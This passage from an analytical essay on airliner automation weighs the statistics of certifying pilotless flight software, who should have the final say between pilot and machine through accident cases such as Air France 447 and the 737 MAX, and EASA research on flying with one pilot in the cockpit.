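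| Saves per million flights (invented) | Share the software must handle if it has no faults | Share it must handle if its faults cause 0.06 accidents per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | 40% |
| 1 | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 99.88% | 99.94% |

If pilots save only one flight in 10 million, software that made no mistakes of its own could lose all of those flights and still be safer than pilots, but if they save one in 10,000, even very good software would make flying more dangerous. Lutat, who flies the Boeing 777, writes that serious failures, incapacitated pilots and skilful emergency landings occur "all the time". Someone who thinks modern aircraft rarely need rescuing could agree with him about how often pilots make mistakes but disagree about whether to replace them.

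Some saves should not count. PARC/CAST includes pilots' own errors among the risks that pilots manage, but an aircraft without pilots would not need a first officer to catch a captain's mistake. But P should include only the accidents that software would avoid, not those in which it would misjudge the same icy runway as a pilot. The formula also leaves out accidents that pilots did not cause but that faster or more precise software could have prevented, and including them would strengthen the case for software.

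### What test flights can prove

N and M are both rates of very rare events, so they are hard to measure. Suppose that serious failures occur independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

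If none of Joby's 800 or so automated flight hours included a serious failure, they show only that the rate of such failures is below about 4 per 1,000 hours (3/800). At that rate, an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would have about 11 serious failures a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 800 hours is too few to show it.

The usual certification target for a catastrophic failure condition, one expected to destroy the aircraft or kill most of those aboard, is at most one occurrence per billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

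It would be easier to show that software has no more fatal accidents than airlines do now. At one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, this takes 3 × 5.6 million, or 16.8 million, flights without a fatal accident. The world's airlines make that many in about five months, but an operator with 100 pilotless freighters, each making four flights a day, would need 115 years. The software would also have to be much safer than today's airlines to have a good chance of passing, because software that was exactly as safe would average three fatal accidents in 16.8 million flights and have a 95 percent chance of failing.

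This arithmetic assumes that the software stays the same and that the test flights resemble ordinary service. An update could add a new fault, so the hours flown before it are weaker evidence about the new version. Hours flown in clear weather are also poor evidence of how the software would handle ice or thunderstorms.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of any software on which lives depend, because doing so would require far too much testing.

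Butler and Finelli also considered ways to reduce the testing. Reliability growth models predict future failure rates from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, but they found that these models still required too much testing. Separate teams could also write several versions of a program that check one another. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams can misread the same specification or get the same difficult case wrong, and checking that joint failures are that rare takes as much testing as before.

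Other specialists have largely agreed about the limits of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* discusses IEC 61508, an international safety standard that highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

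The main reply is that engineers need not rely on testing alone. They can prove mathematically that some programs meet their specifications, or put a simple, verified monitor in charge of a complex controller (run-time assurance). These methods can justify much more confidence than flight hours alone, but they do not show that the specification covers every situation the aircraft will meet.

Simulators can run billions of hours of flight, but they include only the failures somebody thought to model. Some of the major incidents PARC/CAST reviewed involved failures the designers had not anticipated, and people the group interviewed worried that failures without a checklist were becoming more common as aircraft systems became more integrated. Pilots have had to handle such failures with their general knowledge of the aircraft, and a simulator is least useful for testing whether software could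 do the same.

Airlines could get better evidence by running the software silently on ordinary flights and recording what it would have done whenever the crew had to intervene. A few million such flights would replace a guess about h with a measurement, though they would not prove a failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers would still have to judge whether the software's plan would have succeeded, because once the crew has acted, nobody can observe how the flight would have gone under the software.

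Experience in service would also take time to show whether a machine is safer than pilots. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, when the fatal accident rate is one in 10 million operations, a safety change can take up to six years to show in accident statistics. Thousands of other changes happen in the meantime, so it is very hard to tell which one made the difference.

### How much safer the software should be

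Even with good evidence, requiring an equivalent level of safety would not give a regulator a single threshold, because crews and airlines differ. IATA reports 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025 for its member airlines and 3.09 for other airlines. Software that matched the global average of 1.32 would raise the accident rate for IATA members and greatly reduce it for the others.

The argument for accepting software that is only as safe as pilots, or slightly safer, is that a death matters equally whatever caused it. Advocates of self-driving cars often argue this way. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, so cars that were only 10 percent safer than human drivers could save many lives if they came into wide use now. Engineers could also improve the cars faster by learning from that use. On this view, people who insist on near-perfect cars are accepting preventable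 deaths.

This argument is much weaker for airlines, because their risk is already so low. An average of 198 people a year died on board from 2021 to 2025, so software that reduced deaths by 10 percent would save about 20 lives a year. One additional crash like Air India 171, which killed 241 people on board, would cancel out 12 years of that benefit. Software could also add more accidents than it could prevent. Airlines had eight fatal accidents in 2025, which is the most that even perfect software could have prevented. Software that had one fatal accident per million flights would have about 39 a year.

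If perfect software would prevent two-thirds of the deaths, waiting five years to deploy it would still mean about 650 avoidable deaths. But nobody has perfect software, and current evidence could not distinguish it from software considerably worse than a crew.

Waiting would lead to fewer deaths if software worked alongside pilots in the meantime, as Merlin proposes, because that help would prevent some of them. Developers would also keep gaining experience from those flights.

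The argument against delaying automation is stronger where flying is more dangerous. When the only pilot of a light aircraft has collapsed, the passengers should use Garmin's Autoland even if it is far less reliable than an airline crew, because they would probably die otherwise. Regions with high accident rates may also have more to gain, though pilots are only part of the problem there. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of accidents worldwide in 2025, and replacing pilots would not remove hazards such as obstacles near runways.

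Software estimated to be only as safe as two healthy pilots should not replace them on an airliner, because the estimate could easily be wrong and the same fault could affect a whole fleet before anyone found it. A regulator could reasonably require the software to be safer by a margin large enough to cover that uncertainty, and reduce the margin as the evidence improves.

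## Who should have the last word in flight, the pilot or the machine

Pilots and software already share control of most aircraft, and sometimes they disagree. A pilot may pull the nose up while a computer pushes it down, or do nothing while the aircraft dives at a hillside. Engineers have to decide in advance whose command the aircraft will follow, and they have three main options:

- The human can always override the machine. A pilot can switch off an ordinary autopilot with a button. On the Boeing 777, the controls grow heavier as the aircraft nears a stall, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the limit.
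- The machine can override the human within limits. In normal operation, an Airbus airliner's computers ignore any command that would stall it.
- The human cannot override the machine. Boeing has patented such a system for use against hijackers.

The choice depends on who is more likely to be right. Let q be the probability that the machine is right when the two disagree, H the harm if the aircraft follows a mistaken human, and M the harm if it follows a mistaken machine. Giving the machine the last word leads to less harm on average if:

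(1 − q)M < qH

If letting the wrong one prevail would destroy the aircraft in either case, the machine should have the last word only when it is right in more than half of its disagreements with the pilot. A computer that is almost always right can still fail this test, because pilots may rarely oppose it except when one of its sensors has failed. How often the machine is right in a disagreement also varies from one situation to another, so one setting may not suit the whole flight.

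### Pilots with full authority

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and both engines of the Airbus A320 lost nearly all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger considered two airports, judged that he could reach neither, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people aboard survived. In simulator runs for the official investigation, pilots could reach a runway only if they turned towards it at once. When investigators added a 35-second delay before the turn, to allow time for working out what had happened, the aircraft crashed.

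The computers also helped by keeping the wings from stalling when Sullenberger pulled the stick all the way back just before touchdown. This stall protection still worked because he had started the small generator in the tail before reaching that step in the checklist. The rescue is good evidence for letting a person choose where to land, and it also supports letting a machine limit the angle of attack.

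Germanwings flight 9525 shows the danger of giving a pilot full authority. On 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out. Lubitz set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, and the autopilot flew the A320 down as instructed. It hit the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people aboard. French investigators found that Lubitz had briefly selected the same altitude several times on the previous flight that morning.

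Software with a map of the terrain could have rejected a target altitude of 100 feet over the Alps. But if pilots could override that software, Lubitz could have overridden it too.

### Air France 447

An Airbus normally limits what its pilots can do, but it can lose the sensor data it needs for this. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447, an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people aboard. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched to a mode without stall protection. The captain was on his rest break, so two co-pilots were at the controls. The flight recorders give this sequence:

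| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot on the right takes control and soon begins pulling the nose up. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot announces that they have lost the speed readings. |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins. The pilot flying adds thrust and keeps pulling. |
| About 65 seconds | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet and begins to fall. |
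| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea. |

A pilot must lower the nose to recover from a stall. The co-pilot did this briefly, but the warning system made it harder to recognise that this was the right response. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, so when he lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

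The original fault lasted only about a minute, and the left speed display recovered after 29 seconds. The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings returned. French investigators found that the co-pilots, who had full authority once the automation disengaged, had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

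### The 737 MAX

In principle, the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had the last word. The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. They could stop MCAS altogether with two other switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

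On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The official report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), examines Boeing's assumptions about how quickly a crew would recognise and react to such a failure. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor among the investigators' nine contributing factors. The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, when the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-off switches and reached Jakarta.

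Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then, pilots knew the system existed. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for stopping it, but had not required formal training. The crew used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months.

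Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the crash. The Ethiopian report named only MCAS and its faulty input as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) replied that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off the sensor, and that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), accepted the findings on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance.

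Both sides may be right. A well-prepared crew could stop MCAS, but of the three airline crews who faced the fault, only one saved the aircraft. A certification argument that relies on pilots to override a system therefore needs evidence that ordinary crews can do so in the time available, with alarms sounding and misleading instrument readings.

### Qantas 72

On Qantas flight 72, the error came from software meant to protect the aircraft. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008. One of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in every measurement. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers.

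The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick and at first felt no response. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

Airbus had designed the computers to ignore a brief false reading by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds after detecting a spike. But if another spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers could accept it as real. Airbus has since changed the algorithm so that bad data from one unit cannot have this effect.

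Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) quotes the investigators' finding that the QF72 nose dive was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. No realistic programme of test flights would have found the fault. The investigators never established why the unit sent false data.

The Qantas 72 accident shows why any limit that a pilot cannot override must keep working correctly when a sensor fails. It does not show that stall protection does more harm than good, since nobody died and the same kind of protection helped Sullenberger land on the Hudson.

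### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has a system that takes control from a fighter pilot for a few seconds. It is meant to prevent the main cause of death among F-16 pilots, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a hard turn drains blood from the pilot's brain and causes unconsciousness, or when the pilot becomes disoriented or fixates on a target.

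The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that when a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It acts only at the last instant, and the pilot can override it.

The delay makes the system much more likely to be right when it acts. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, explain that it intervenes only after the point where a human pilot would have pulled up. A pilot who has not pulled up by then is probably unconscious or unaware of the danger. The designers ranked the system's main task last among their requirements: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". They had a practical reason to avoid false alarms, since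 one pilot in a study of trust said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

When a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre, Auto GCAS began the recovery, and the student woke up and pulled harder. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Hobbs and Li gave the same totals in 2023.

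The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to flying into the ground and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The developers have an interest in the system's reputation, but their estimate is not the only support for it. An unconscious pilot in a diving aircraft has little chance of recovering in time, so it is much easier to tell what would have happened without the system than in most airline incidents.

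Airliners could not copy the manoeuvre exactly, because certification rules generally require them to withstand only 2.5g. A similar system would have to act earlier, when a competent crew might still be about to pull up. It would therefore interfere more often, especially on approaches between mountains. If the pilot could override it, as an F-16 pilot can, it would not have stopped Lubitz.

### Garmin Autoland in Colorado

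Garmin's Autoland can fly a light aircraft for much longer than Auto GCAS flies a fighter. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands, and stops the engines. A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air B200 with only its two pilots aboard rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's emergency systems engaged automatically, descended, and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

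On the way, Autoland broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says this was wrong. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports the company's account that both pilots put on oxygen masks immediately and deliberately left the system in control, which the company called "conservative judgment". AOPA reports that both walked off the aircraft and that nobody needed medical treatment, which fits the company's claim that the pilots were conscious.

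The operator, not investigators, claims that the crew chose to leave Autoland on. The FAA statement in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* says that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating. It does not say whether the crew was incapacitated or why Autoland remained on.

The landing is good evidence that Autoland can handle a real emergency descent and landing. According to the operator, though, the pilots were conscious and could have taken over. The false broadcast shows a weakness in how the system detects whether a pilot is incapacitated. It engaged because the cabin air had become too thin, which makes unconsciousness likely but does not prove it. The mistake did no harm because the crew could still switch the system off. Otherwise, two healthy pilots would have lost control of their aircraft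 for the rest of the flight.

### The autopilot nobody could switch off

After hijackers used airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001, Boeing worked on an autopilot that would take control away from everyone aboard, and received a patent in 2006. The pilots or onboard sensors could activate the system, as could a government agency by radio or satellite. The aircraft would then fly to a chosen airfield and land. The crew would have no way to switch the system off, so a hijacker could not force them to do it.

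This would remove much of the reason to storm a cockpit. It might also have saved Germanwings 9525, which descended slowly enough that someone on the ground could have sent a command. But there is no public evidence that any airliner carries such a system, and safety concerns, including the fear of hacking, have kept it out of service. An attacker who gained access to the remote command could take over an aircraft without boarding it, and the pilots could not take back control.

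False activations are also a serious problem. At the 2025 level of airline traffic, a system that engaged wrongly once in a million flights would take control from healthy crews about 39 times a year. Most of those flights might land safely, but on some of them a faulty sensor could have both triggered the system and given it wrong data for flying the aircraft.

A safeguard that people cannot override can be dangerous if its designers were wrong about who the threat would be. Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the 2001 attacks to keep hijackers out, but on Germanwings 9525 the door kept out the captain, the person most likely to have saved the flight.

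An airliner is therefore safer if its crew can switch the automation off, except where the machine acts briefly, under narrow conditions, and on information that one failed sensor cannot corrupt. This rule leaves some risk from pilots like Lubitz. Airlines can reduce that risk with measures such as medical checks and a second person in the cockpit, which still let the crew correct a faulty machine.

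### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An override is useful only if the pilot is still good enough to use it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that operator with whatever they could not automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

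Monitoring the machine and taking over from it both become harder as the machine improves. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert pilot who has only been monitoring may fly like a beginner. A pilot who takes over also needs time to work out what is happening. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. And if a computer makes decisions faster or better than people can, a person cannot reliably check those decisions as they happen.

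Failures that need a pilot are usually unlike routine flying, so the pilot who takes over must be more skilled than average, despite having had less practice. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet a fault that occurs once in 28 million hours, on average, once every 35,000 years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that later generations of operators would lack the experience of running the process manually, which early automated plants had relied on.

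One response is to have pilots fly more, by landing by hand in good weather and practicing stalls and instrument failures in simulators. In 2013, the FAA ordered US airlines to add training in recovery from full stalls. Such practice addresses the weakness that Air France 447 exposed, and pilots who regularly fly by hand should also notice sooner when the automation behaves oddly. But crews normally keep the autopilot on at cruising altitude, where air traffic rules leave little vertical distance between aircraft. Simulators also can't prepare pilots for faults that nobody has foreseen, as Bainbridge pointed out. And flying by hand allows some errors that the autopilot would avoid.

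The opposite response is to remove the pilot. If no pilot has to take over, pilots' loss of skill cannot cause a crash, and designers can no longer treat returning control to the crew as a solution. Software could have held Air France 447's pitch and thrust for the minute that its speed readings were unreliable. Removing the pilot is reasonable for failures that engineers understand well enough to program for.

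The argument for removing the pilot is much less convincing for the 737 MAX, where the software acted on false data and the crew was the last defence. Bainbridge noted that designers' errors are a major source of operating problems, and removing the pilot leaves nobody aboard to correct them. Until software can deal with faults in its own sensors and design, giving airline pilots more practice is better than removing them.

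Moving the pilot to the ground doesn't solve Bainbridge's problem either. A remote supervisor who watches several aircraft would fly even less than an airline captain does, and would have to understand a sudden failure through a data link. The problem would disappear only if the aircraft could complete every flight safely without a pilot or remote supervisor taking over.

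## Taking one pilot out of the cockpit

An airline could use fewer pilots without removing them all. It could let one of two pilots sleep during cruise while the other flew alone (eMCO), or fly with a single pilot from gate to gate (SiPO). Researchers have studied both ideas with airline pilots in simulators. In June 2025, EASA published a study it had commissioned, in which the researchers concluded that nobody could yet show either arrangement to be as safe as flying with two pilots.

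### From five crew members to two

In the 1940s, a long-haul airliner could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and new navigation equipment later replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel, lasted longest.

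Smaller jets such as the DC-9 had flown with two pilots since the 1960s, but the American pilots' union, ALPA, wanted a third crew member on the next generation, including the DC-9-80 and the Boeing 757 and 767. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan appointed a task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, to settle the dispute. It concluded that two pilots could fly these aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. New airliners soon had no flight engineer's seat, and accident rates kept falling.

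This precedent shows that a union's safety objection can be wrong, and that automation can replace a crew member without making flying more dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about going from two pilots to one, because a lone pilot has nobody to check their actions or take over from them. When the flight engineer was removed, engineers had automated most of that job, and the two remaining pilots could still back each other up in both ways.

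Suppose, for illustration, that each crew member becomes incapacitated on one flight in 10 million, independently of the others. Two pilots would then both be incapacitated on one flight in 100 trillion, so a third crew member would barely reduce the risk. With one pilot per aircraft, about four of the 38.7 million airline flights in 2025 would have had nobody fit to fly. Real cases are not fully independent, because smoke or bad food can affect a whole crew, but going from two crew members to one still adds far more risk than going from three to two.

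### NASA's experiments

NASA studied single-pilot airliners during the 2010s. In an experiment at its Ames Research Center, pairs of pilots flew together while physically separated, as a captain and a helper on the ground would be. The pilots strongly preferred sitting side by side, and some became confused about what the other had done.

Bailey and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center later used a Boeing 737-800 simulator to compare two-pilot crews, reduced crews and pilots flying alone, in normal flight and after system failures. They reported in 2017 that pilots flying alone had significantly heavier workloads and rated safety lower, but overcame every failure. The cockpit had only the equipment of its day, so the experiment tested removing a pilot without adding new equipment to do that pilot's work.

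### The test and the baseline

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by all jets and any other aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. A manufacturer that wants an exception for eMCO must show an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the new arrangement is at least as safe as the one it replaces, and the two-pilot requirement remains in place if the evidence is inconclusive.

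Even with two pilots in the cockpit, one is sometimes asleep. European guidance lets one pilot nap there for up to 45 minutes to counter unexpected fatigue, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Hilditch et al. (2020) found that 44 pilots at a long-haul airline took such naps on 46 percent of 239 flights. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots who take turns in the cockpit. Under eMCO, two pilots would take turns sleeping, so the airline could operate such a flight without the extra pilots. The solo segments would last up to 150 minutes and would be planned in advance, not used as a remedy for unexpected fatigue.

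EASA's contractors, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, described how two pilots divide their work today. They then went through more than 20 situations, from a routine radio call to a fuel leak or a hijacking, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep (Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They drew on published research, industry interviews, a pilot survey and two simulator experiments.

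This method is good at finding tasks that nobody would do while the second pilot is resting. It does not produce an accident rate, and it can be too strict. EASA's definition of eMCO requires an equivalent *overall* level of safety, so a new cockpit could be worse at catching slips but make up for it with a feature such as an automatic emergency descent. Comparing one task at a time cannot show whether the feature makes up for the loss.

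### The A320 experiment

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a trial in a German A320 simulator. The researchers planned for ten crews to visit twice each but could recruit only five crews, for one visit each. The pilots arrived at 3:00 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep on average. At 6:30 the first officer lay back with a sleeping mask and earplugs, and the captain flew alone.

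Two crews completed the full 150 minutes. After 67 minutes, air traffic control told the other three that their destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, the source of the final report's 80 percent figure. Several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. But the captains were already short of sleep when they started, and the researchers did not allow coffee or sugary drinks. No crew flew the same cruise with both pilots awake, so the trial cannot separate the effect of flying alone from that of having had very little sleep.

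The engine fire gave a more encouraging result. The table shows the average number of minutes from the fire warning to each step.

| Step | Second pilot just woken (3 crews) | Both pilots back on duty for 40 minutes (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Press the fire button | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 | 1.8 |
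| Clear the fire warning | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The two groups completed the urgent steps in about the same time. Much of the gap in the time taken to clear the warning, which is not urgent, came from one crew that needed 11 minutes. The researchers had too few crews to run statistical tests. One first officer judged himself unfit to act after waking, so his captain did both jobs.

Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, according to the studies that Zon and Roelen reviewed. The first officers whose sleep the researchers could record had been awake for about four minutes when the fire began, and none had woken from deep sleep. The trial suggests that a recently woken pilot can help with a well-rehearsed checklist, but it is poor evidence about decisions that no checklist covers.

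### The A350 experiment

The other experiment tested those decisions. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two scenarios in an A350 simulator in Munich. The "resting" captain did not sleep. A researcher led him to a briefing room or coffee bar and brought him back when the other pilot called. The crews knew that events would cut each solo segment short, so the experiment measured workload and judgement but had little to do with fatigue.

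In one scenario, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critically ill. The weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. One pilot flying alone chose Lisbon without noticing the closure, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the captain returned. Zon and Roelen cite this as an example of how vulnerable one person's decisions are.

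They do not mention that a returning captain in another crew made the same mistake. He also chose Lisbon, and that crew eventually diverted to Rabat. The second pilot can therefore be the one who is wrong. Two pilots who have been apart must also re-establish a shared understanding of the flight, and they can lose information in doing so. Both mistakes count against eMCO, but only the lone pilot's is evidence about flying alone.

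Most of these pilots were not overwhelmed by being alone. In the medical scenario, they rated the mental demand of their time alone at a median of 3 out of 10, and most were satisfied with their performance. Those who called the captain back early reported a lower workload than those who waited. The other scenario, in which two hydraulic systems failed one after the other, was harder. Workload varied widely between crews and was very high for some pilots. Pilots thought one person could complete the recovery only with a working autopilot.

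The experiment also exposed a weakness in the procedure. To allow for sleep inertia, the researchers told returning captains not to touch the controls or join in decisions for 15 minutes. In the medical scenario, captains in five of the nine crews broke this rule. Several pilots called it unrealistic, especially for a pilot in command whose aircraft is in trouble. These captains were wide awake, so breaking the rule did no harm. A captain who had been asleep might do the same, and Zon and Roelen note that people tend to overestimate how well they have recovered.

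### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

Pilots easily notice when a colleague collapses, but a colleague who is confused, drowsy or having a minor stroke may still sit upright and answer questions. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen use that average as the standard for an automatic monitor, and they found no instrument that meets it.

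An eye-tracking camera can measure how long the eyelids stay closed, but it may fail with sunglasses or in difficult light. Electrodes would be more accurate, but the researchers expect pilots to reject them. Software can look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may make none at all for a long time during cruise. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but this would catch problems late, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. A colleague can also notice sweating or a change in skin colour, and ask a question.

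The 90-second figure is a weak basis for a certification standard because it comes from one experiment more than 50 years old. A quick response also matters less in cruise than near the ground. If the autopilot is working, an aircraft can usually fly safely for several minutes while its pilot is unconscious. The delay becomes dangerous if something else fails at the same time, or if an impaired pilot gives the aircraft bad instructions.

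Milder impairment may be common. EASA's researchers had about 6,300 replies to an online survey of pilots, 4,161 of which included information about incapacitation or impairment. In *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) estimate from these replies that pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a flight with two 150-minute solo segments would have about a 1 percent chance of such an episode while one pilot was alone. The true rate could be quite different because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation, many replies probably describe tiredness, and pilots cannot report episodes they failed to notice.

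Accident records from 1980 to 1989 show 51 cases in which a pilot became incapacitated on a scheduled US airline flight, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. Those small aircraft had none of today's emergency automation, so a modern airliner with one pilot should do better. Still, the record explains why regulators are reluctant to rely on one person's health.

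### Problems with a sleeping colleague

If an airliner loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can think clearly enough to help themselves for only about 15 to 30 seconds. The pilot at the controls reaches for a mask, but a pilot asleep in a bunk must wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask in that time. Zon and Roelen were not sure this is possible.

The flying pilot cannot leave the seat either. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, which is less than the longest solo segment. A pilot who cannot wait must call a colleague who may still be half asleep. This would happen far more often than an engine fire, and the researchers treat a pilot who needs the toilet as incapacitated.

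Cross-checking is the hardest job to replace. One pilot now confirms that the other has shut down the correct engine or entered the correct altitude. Software could check some predictable actions like these, but Zon and Roelen found no system or procedure that could replace a colleague's judgement in general. A lone pilot can recheck a decision, but will often miss an error the second time because of the same misunderstanding that caused it.

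### "Not demonstrated" and "unsafe"

Zon and Roelen conclude that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". If A₂ is the accident rate with two pilots and A₁ the rate under eMCO, a manufacturer has to show that:

A₁ ≤ A₂

The researchers found too little evidence for this. They also did not show the opposite, A₁ > A₂, and could not have with 14 crews in two simulators.

The researchers also lacked information that only the manufacturers had. Companies told them that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition and help a returning pilot catch up, but did not explain how these systems would work. EASA therefore limits the result to current cockpit designs and to what the research could cover. Unions cannot use it as evidence that the new cockpit failed a test. Manufacturers that keep their designs secret also have little reason to complain that outsiders could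 not confirm their safety.

The researchers could find no adequate substitute for certain jobs, such as noticing subtle illness and catching a colleague's error, so the finding reflects more than a lack of data. An airline that introduced eMCO in today's cockpits would probably be accepting more risk, though nobody can say how much.

### Airbus, EASA and the pilots' campaign

Airbus described eMCO in December 2022 as an ambition for long-haul flights. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's summary of its proposals, the company wants a cockpit that manages a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, reduces workload, helps with system failures and lets the pilot take a toilet break safely. These aims closely match the study's list of problems, so Airbus and its critics seem to agree about what the second pilot does, but they disagree about whether equipment can do it.

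Pilots' associations, including ALPA, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international federation of pilots' unions, have campaigned together for at least two pilots in the cockpit at all times. The ECA's slogan is "One means none". That is an exaggeration, since most of the lone pilots in the A350 simulator coped well, but it is true if the lone pilot falls ill or asleep. The associations are also protecting jobs, while airlines are looking for savings. FLYER reported that, after the study appeared, the ECA thought the single-pilot idea had stalled for the time being.

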